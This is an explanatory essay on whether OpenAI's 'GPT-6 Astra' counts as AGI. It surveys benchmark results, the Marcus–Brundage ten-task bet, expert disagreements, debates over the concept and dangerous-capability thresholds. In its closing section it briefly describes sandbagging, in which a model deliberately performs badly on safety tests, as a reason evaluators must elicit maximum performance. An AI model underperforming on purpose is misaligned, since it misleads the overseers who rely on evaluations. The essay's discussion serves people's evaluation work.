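The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Its list includes the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, the anytime test, DeepMind's levels and METR's time horizon. It also includes less familiar tests, such as the Lovelace Test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a system must pass any test that someone can construct from the objects in a room, without its engineers knowing the test in advance.

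Astra had direct results on only some of these. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence is reasonable background, but it doesn't show that Astra would do equally well, because the three-party Turing study found that GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on its prompt.

The most direct evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score was close to the maximum if the harness preserved its reasoning. OpenAI had also reported results on many other benchmarks, including these:

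| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a computer's command line) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions, with tools) | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These scores are hard to use as evidence for or against AGI without human baselines. A score of 57% on specialist questions from many subjects could be far higher than any one person would get, while 41% on office tasks could be lower than an ordinary employee's score.

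OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch, Constantin reported on 6 September. The article's introduction attributes the changes to OpenAI, though an attached summary can be read as attributing them to ARC Prize. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores were the same when EconoTimes reported them seven weeks later. The date of the figures matters when comparing Astra with another model, but the revisions couldn't refute Brockman or Huang, because neither had said what score would count as AGI.

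Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. According to AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

The discovery was therefore not evidence that Astra could make such discoveries. If one of a company's systems proves theorems and another keeps accounts, the company can offer both services, but it hasn't shown that either system can do both. Most definitions of AGI require one system to have the whole range of abilities. Astra's own contribution was to translate a long proof into a form that a computer can check, which is difficult work and does count as evidence about Astra. The stronger model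 is also relevant to Brockman's looser claim of an "AGI era", which partly concerned what OpenAI was about to release.

### The ten tasks

Marcus did name conditions in advance. At the end of 2024 he made a bet at 10:1 odds with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks for AI to accomplish by the end of 2027:

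1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and characters, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
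6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can verify.

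Brundage needs eight of the ten to win. AGI Society describes that threshold as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and he wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on them. Astra already had results relevant to at least two. It learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games efficiently, which bears on the fourth task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof bears on the tenth. But that task covers arbitrary proofs, so one success isn't enough, and some of OpenAI's machine-checked files from that autumn did not state the theorem claimed in their paper.

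The count of zero also depends on how strictly one reads the tasks. One reader complained that the bet doesn't specify repeatability, so a single brief without an invented case might count as a success. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code could be a modest task or a very hard one. Asked about ambiguous films, Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion. That will help them reach sensible decisions, but it makes the current score hard for anyone else to calculate.

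Several readers made a more basic objection, which Forrester repeated in September, that some of the tasks require far more than human-level ability. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-quality book or an Oscar-quality screenplay, or make a Nobel-quality discovery. A system that did everything else on the list would score seven, so it would need at least one of these achievements to reach eight, and almost everyone would fail the same test.

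The threshold therefore works better as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one. A system that did eight such different things would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but one that did only seven might still have the abilities of an ordinary educated adult. So even if Marcus was right about Astra's low score, that score didn't prove that Astra wasn't AGI.

Forrester also accused Marcus of shifting the debate. Marcus had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but his reply to Huang cited the ten tasks from his earlier bet. The accusation is partly unfair, because the bet came before the definition and both existed before Astra. But a critic with two standards can cite whichever one a system fails. Marcus could answer the complaint by saying whether he would accept a system that met the ability-based definition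 but did only five of the ten tasks.

### Sceptics and supporters

Most of the sceptics accepted that Astra was a real advance. Marcus called it impressive and felt vindicated because it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had long recommended. He mainly questioned how robust this ability was outside tests, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access.

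Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is useful because anyone with access to Astra can test it by comparing the system with children of that age. Walsh would need to say whether physical tasks count, since Astra can't tie a shoelace, for example.

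Johnson objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, and she concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI. Her argument is a good reason to reject a confident announcement, but it supports suspending judgement better than it supports a confident denial.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that external evaluators and benchmark creators also questioned the scores, attributing Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation instead of general intelligence. That could be true of some of OpenAI's own results, but it explains the ARC-AGI-3 result less well, because ARC Prize ran that test itself and its adapter gave the model no strategy.

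The most detailed support came from Forrester, a consultancy that had published its criteria in August 2025. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, starting with "competent" AGI, and judged systems on tool-building, self-learning and collaboration. In September 2026 Forrester concluded that Astra had reached the first stage. Astra had written its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games and had learned from its mistakes, though only within a session. Forrester considered collaboration the weakest of the three criteria, "the thin leg", because current models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

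Forrester had published its criteria 13 months earlier, which gave its verdict more weight than a new definition would have had. The first stage in those criteria requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions. But the system only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, while most definitions of AGI require much more breadth. Someone could therefore accept all of Forrester's observations about Astra and still disagree that it is AGI.

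Others thought the announcement was years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, had argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, and he repeated the argument in Scientific American. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they weren't very good. In people, language is separate enough from other faculties that someone can lose it after brain damage and still play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

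Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed with him in the same article. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet and would learn much better than people do, from much less material. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently criticised the term, calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age.

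### Which disagreements evidence could settle

These disputes can be separated by whether the two sides expect Astra to behave differently. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on how Astra would perform on every possible task and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Walsh and someone who thinks Astra can do everything a child can do at a keyboard would make different predictions about its performance, and one of them would be wrong.

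| Position | Type of disagreement | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh: an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't | Fact | Giving children and Astra the same simple tasks |
| Marcus: Astra will struggle with open-ended work | Fact | Independent trials in ordinary workplaces |
| Goertzel: Astra lacks a creative spark | Both | Agreeing on what counts as creative, then blind judging |
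| Forrester: Astra is "competent" AGI | Mostly definition | Deciding whether supervised work in one domain is enough |
| Bach: a truly intelligent system learns from far less data | Mostly definition | Deciding whether efficient learning is required |
| Agüera y Arcas: the first language models were AGI | Definition | Deciding how capable a general system must be |

By December, new evidence had emerged on some of the factual questions. METR found in November that Astra could finish software and research tasks that take a person about a working week. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had written early in the year that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning. That claim now needs qualifying, at least for work whose results are easy to check.

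In the same reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down AI's mathematical results, arguing that these mainly recombined known techniques and that some of the Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. But many people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude proved in November, and on the invariant subspace problem. The argument about recombination is harder to assess, since Claude's counterexample to the latter adapted an earlier construction.

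The September statements came too early to show whether the Riemann proof changed anyone's mind, but most of the reasons people gave still hold after it. Agüera y Arcas already thought AGI existed. Bach's complaint was about how much data and computing a system needs, and Walsh's was about simple tasks, which a system could still fail after proving a famous theorem. The proof most directly challenges Goertzel's doubt about creativity. But he was describing his experience with Astra, and the proof came from another company's model, so it is better evidence of what AI can do than of whether he was right about Astra.

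Marcus and Brundage's judges may have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

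## Does the field need an agreed verdict on AGI?

Nobody has settled whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and companies and governments have carried on without an answer. Some researchers would drop the question, either because they think the term is unfit for use or because nothing important follows from the answer. Others want an agreed signal that would let developers and governments act together in time. Most of the decisions probably depend more on particular abilities than on a verdict about AGI, but it can also be hard to prove that a system has or lacks a particular ability.

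### Objections to the concept

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term is a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the finances or ideology of the people using it. Executives attract private and public money by promising that AGI will cure diseases or solve climate change, without having to specify what it is. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed but the Senate later removed.

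OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 explicitly to fund AGI research, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), but its investors had no agreed way to tell whether that research had succeeded.

Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement, but it doesn't show that the concept of AGI is empty. If vagueness lets a company promise AGI without ever being proved wrong, a clear definition with a public test would make that harder. In 2025, Hanna and Bender also described chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, such as predicting words. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so this description is a poor guide to what such programs can do.

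In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal and describe six "traps" that they think the term makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's supposed generality to postpone deciding what it is for, which makes that work harder later. The other four are vague hypotheses that lead to bad science, value judgements presented as technical ones, goals adopted through luck or incentives, and the exclusion of affected communities and other disciplines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them.

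Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition of AGI could avoid the traps. They would still oppose AGI as a goal, partly because they expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them. The September 2026 announcements give this some support, since several careful definitions were available by then and neither Brockman nor Huang used one.

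However, people may need to recognise something that they don't want anyone to aim for. Health officials trying to prevent an epidemic, for example, still need to agree on what counts as a case. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that strong consensus can become crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Their argument is therefore stronger against treating AGI as a goal than against the need to know how close it is.

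### Would anything follow from a verdict?

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that declaring AGI would have no practical implications, whatever definition was used. They expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate effect, and they think people are wrong to expect it to resemble the first nuclear weapon. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly changed world politics.

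Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to write rules. This took decades with electricity and computing. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what tasks a system can do (its capability) from what people let it control (its power). They think people can keep limiting AI's power however capable it becomes.

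One objection to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI is that laboratory tests alone cannot establish whether a system meets it. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could identify AGI only after seeing its effects.

The argument fits the aftermath of the September announcements, which changed little by themselves. It works less well for abilities that have effects without wide adoption. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 led both companies to change their plans, even though neither company had released the models involved. An attacker with such a model wouldn't have to wait for businesses to retrain their staff. Still, officials responded to the discovery without deciding whether the models were AGI, which supports Narayanan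 and Kapoor's view that the label matters little.

AI Snake Oil doubts that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, but concedes that this could be wrong and calls for early warning of it. It notes that a system could be AGI and still be far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without being AGI. METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is one attempt to provide early warning, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AGI.

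### Vague at the edge, or disputed throughout?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is more sympathetic to the concept. He compares progress towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear enough to someone setting out from New York, but near the end of the journey the passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived, because the region has no sharp boundary. On this view, we should expect the current disputes when a system is close to AGI, and they don't show that the concept was empty.

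Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a similar view but thinks it is time to stop using the term. In a 2026 essay she called AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that was useful for pointing at a distant possibility. If AI's abilities had all improved together, a system might have met every definition at about the same time. Because they have improved unevenly, today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Todd, for example, says in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI clearly hasn't reached the point where one would prefer it to a person for almost any job. Someone with another definition could accept this and still say that AGI exists.

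Irving and Toner could both be right, because "AGI" may be a useful general term but too vague for people who need to agree on a specific point. Similarly, "the Bay Area" is a good name for a region, but two people who want to meet there need an address. Toner suggests naming the milestone that matters, such as AI that can fully automate AI research, adapt as well as people do, or survive without people to supply its energy and chips.

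In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described a kind of dispute that continues even after the thing in dispute has arrived. He imagined a sport a little like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team concentrates on bowling fast and another on bowling straight. Both learned the game by imitating the same admired players, but they value different parts of their play. Another match can't settle which team is the champion, because the supporters disagree about what playing well means.

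Gallie thought that art and democracy were concepts of this kind. He said that such a concept must:

- express approval of an achievement
- cover an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently
- remain open to change in new circumstances
- have users who know that others apply it differently

These conditions don't distinguish a real dispute from confusion caused by people using one word for different things. Gallie therefore added that the rivals must all accept the authority of a common example, and that their competition must plausibly help to develop the achievement they admire. In science, by contrast, rival theories compete under accepted methods that can eventually rule one out.

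AGI meets at least some of these conditions. Aguilera Briones, who proposed the June 2026 procedure for judging rival definitions, leaves open whether they share a common example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, though Legg and Hutter's formula was meant to work without reference to it.

The difference between Irving's view and Gallie's should show up when systems get much better. A system that could do every job, learn faster than people and had no gaps in its abilities would satisfy economic, cognitive and learning-based definitions together. Most of the current disagreement would then end, just as the passengers would stop arguing once they reached San Francisco. The remaining critics would mainly be people who require consciousness or a humanlike way of thinking, which a system's performance might never prove. Irving's comparison therefore seems to fit most of the dispute better,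 although it doesn't help anyone who has to decide about a near-AGI system now.

People can also make decisions with a concept they will never agree on. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives examples from medical education, where people argue about "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree. Medical schools still have to decide who passes, and they can set an examination and a pass mark without claiming to know what competence truly means.

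### Could anything serve as a fire alarm?

Coordination between developers is the best reason to want a common measure. Two companies may each be willing to slow down at a dangerous point if the other does too, but if they have only promised to slow down at "AGI", each can sincerely believe that it hasn't got there yet. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI has the same weakness. The companies need a test whose result both will accept, but not a perfect theory of intelligence. A law that applies only above a certain level of capability needs something similar, because a court must be able to decide which systems the law covers.

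The public might also benefit from a clear warning. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that no event would provide one. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

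In Yudkowsky's explanation, people try to look calm while checking how others react, then take each other's calm as a sign that there is no danger. He thinks a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected signs of approaching AGI to be more like the smoke than the alarm, because people can always find another explanation for them.

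When AI does something impressive, observers learn about the task as well as the machine. The first feats AI achieves tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, as with chess. Experts can also fail to foresee advances in their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work on AI safety immediately instead of waiting for a sign that AGI is near.

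The reaction to Astra fits Yudkowsky's prediction that any sign would be arguable. He also expected people to remain about as uncertain until very near the end. That prediction looks weaker, since forecasts of AGI have shortened from decades to years and US defence officials now have a legal duty to plan for it, although he could reply that the end may be near.

Grace (2021), who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, thinks the comparison misunderstands how people respond to danger. Even real fire alarms often fail to get people out. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people accompanied by actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers were reportedly reluctant to leave before paying or finishing their meals.

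On Grace's account, concern usually grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join them. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. An alarm can still help by giving cautious people objective evidence to cite, so they don't have to defend their own judgement.

That suggests a more modest role for a common measure, as a signal to act. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools train them to, and suggested that people could learn to respond to some "semi-arbitrary" advance in AI. An agreed score on a set of private tests could be that signal even if it were a poor definition of AGI. Governments and developers would have to decide on their responses beforehand, because if scores rose as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-3, they would have little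 time to negotiate a plan after the first sign of progress.

### The costs of acting too early or too late

If people recognise a near-AGI system too late, its developer may have released it without enough protection against misuse, or left it poorly guarded against theft. Rival companies may have lost their chance to slow down together. If people recognise one too early, a contract could transfer billions of dollars by mistake, a useful product could sit unused, or a government could rush into an expensive emergency programme. False announcements also make later warnings less credible.

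A simple calculation shows how to compare these costs. Let p be the probability that the system has reached the relevant level. Let L be the cost of failing to act if it has, and E the cost of acting if it hasn't. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × E, or equivalently p > E / (E + L)

If responding too early and responding too late are equally harmful, one should act when the probability that a system is AGI is above 50%. If a late response does 19 times as much harm as an early one, the threshold falls to 5%. A defence planner and an arbitrator could therefore agree that there is a 20% chance that a system is AGI, and the planner could be right to act while the arbitrator was right to wait.

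A low threshold brings many false alarms. If officials acted on 20 separate warnings that each had a 5% chance of being right, about 19 would be wrong, and people might ignore the next one. Early responses should therefore be small and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or tighter security. Officials can save larger measures for stronger evidence.

### Thresholds for particular capabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks AGI is the wrong thing to wait for because AI's abilities are uneven. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports him saying in February that AI might already have dangerous capabilities, so scientists needed to evaluate them carefully. A system that is bad at many ordinary tasks could still be good enough at one dangerous task to cause great harm.

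Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that take this approach. They name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research, and describe the protections a model should have if it reaches a certain level of capability. People who disagree about AGI can still agree that a model with one of these abilities needs better security. The thresholds also cover systems that nobody would call general, and each can have a standard of evidence suited to its risks.

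But developers still have to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse. The company hadn't established that the model was over the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about the biological risks of its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted on a possibility, which is the better choice under the calculation above when missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

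A developer's incentives also differ, because a company that wants to announce AGI benefits from a high score, whereas one that wants to avoid costly protections benefits from a low score. Low scores can be misleading. Changing two ordinary settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If this had been a test of hacking, the first score would have made the model look safer than it was. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators therefore have to show that they tried hard to get the model's best performance.

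Construct validity is a problem here too. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps amateurs make a deadly pathogen by letting them try, so evaluators use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. These may overstate or understate how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Even a well-designed test needs a cut-off for how much help is too much, which raises Irving's problem again on a smaller scale.

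Outsiders also need access to the evidence. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the risks of automated research concerned a specific capability. Avoiding the word "AGI" made the disagreement more precise, but outsiders still had to rely on a reviewer with access to evidence they couldn't see.

Finally, a list of thresholds covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A system could fall just short of the thresholds for hacking and persuasion and still combine the two to run a large fraud. A general system is especially likely to find combinations that its evaluators didn't test. Measures of breadth are therefore useful alongside the thresholds. A sudden rise in performance across many unrelated tasks would be a good reason to test a system for dangers that aren't on the list, though it wouldn't prove that the system was AGI.
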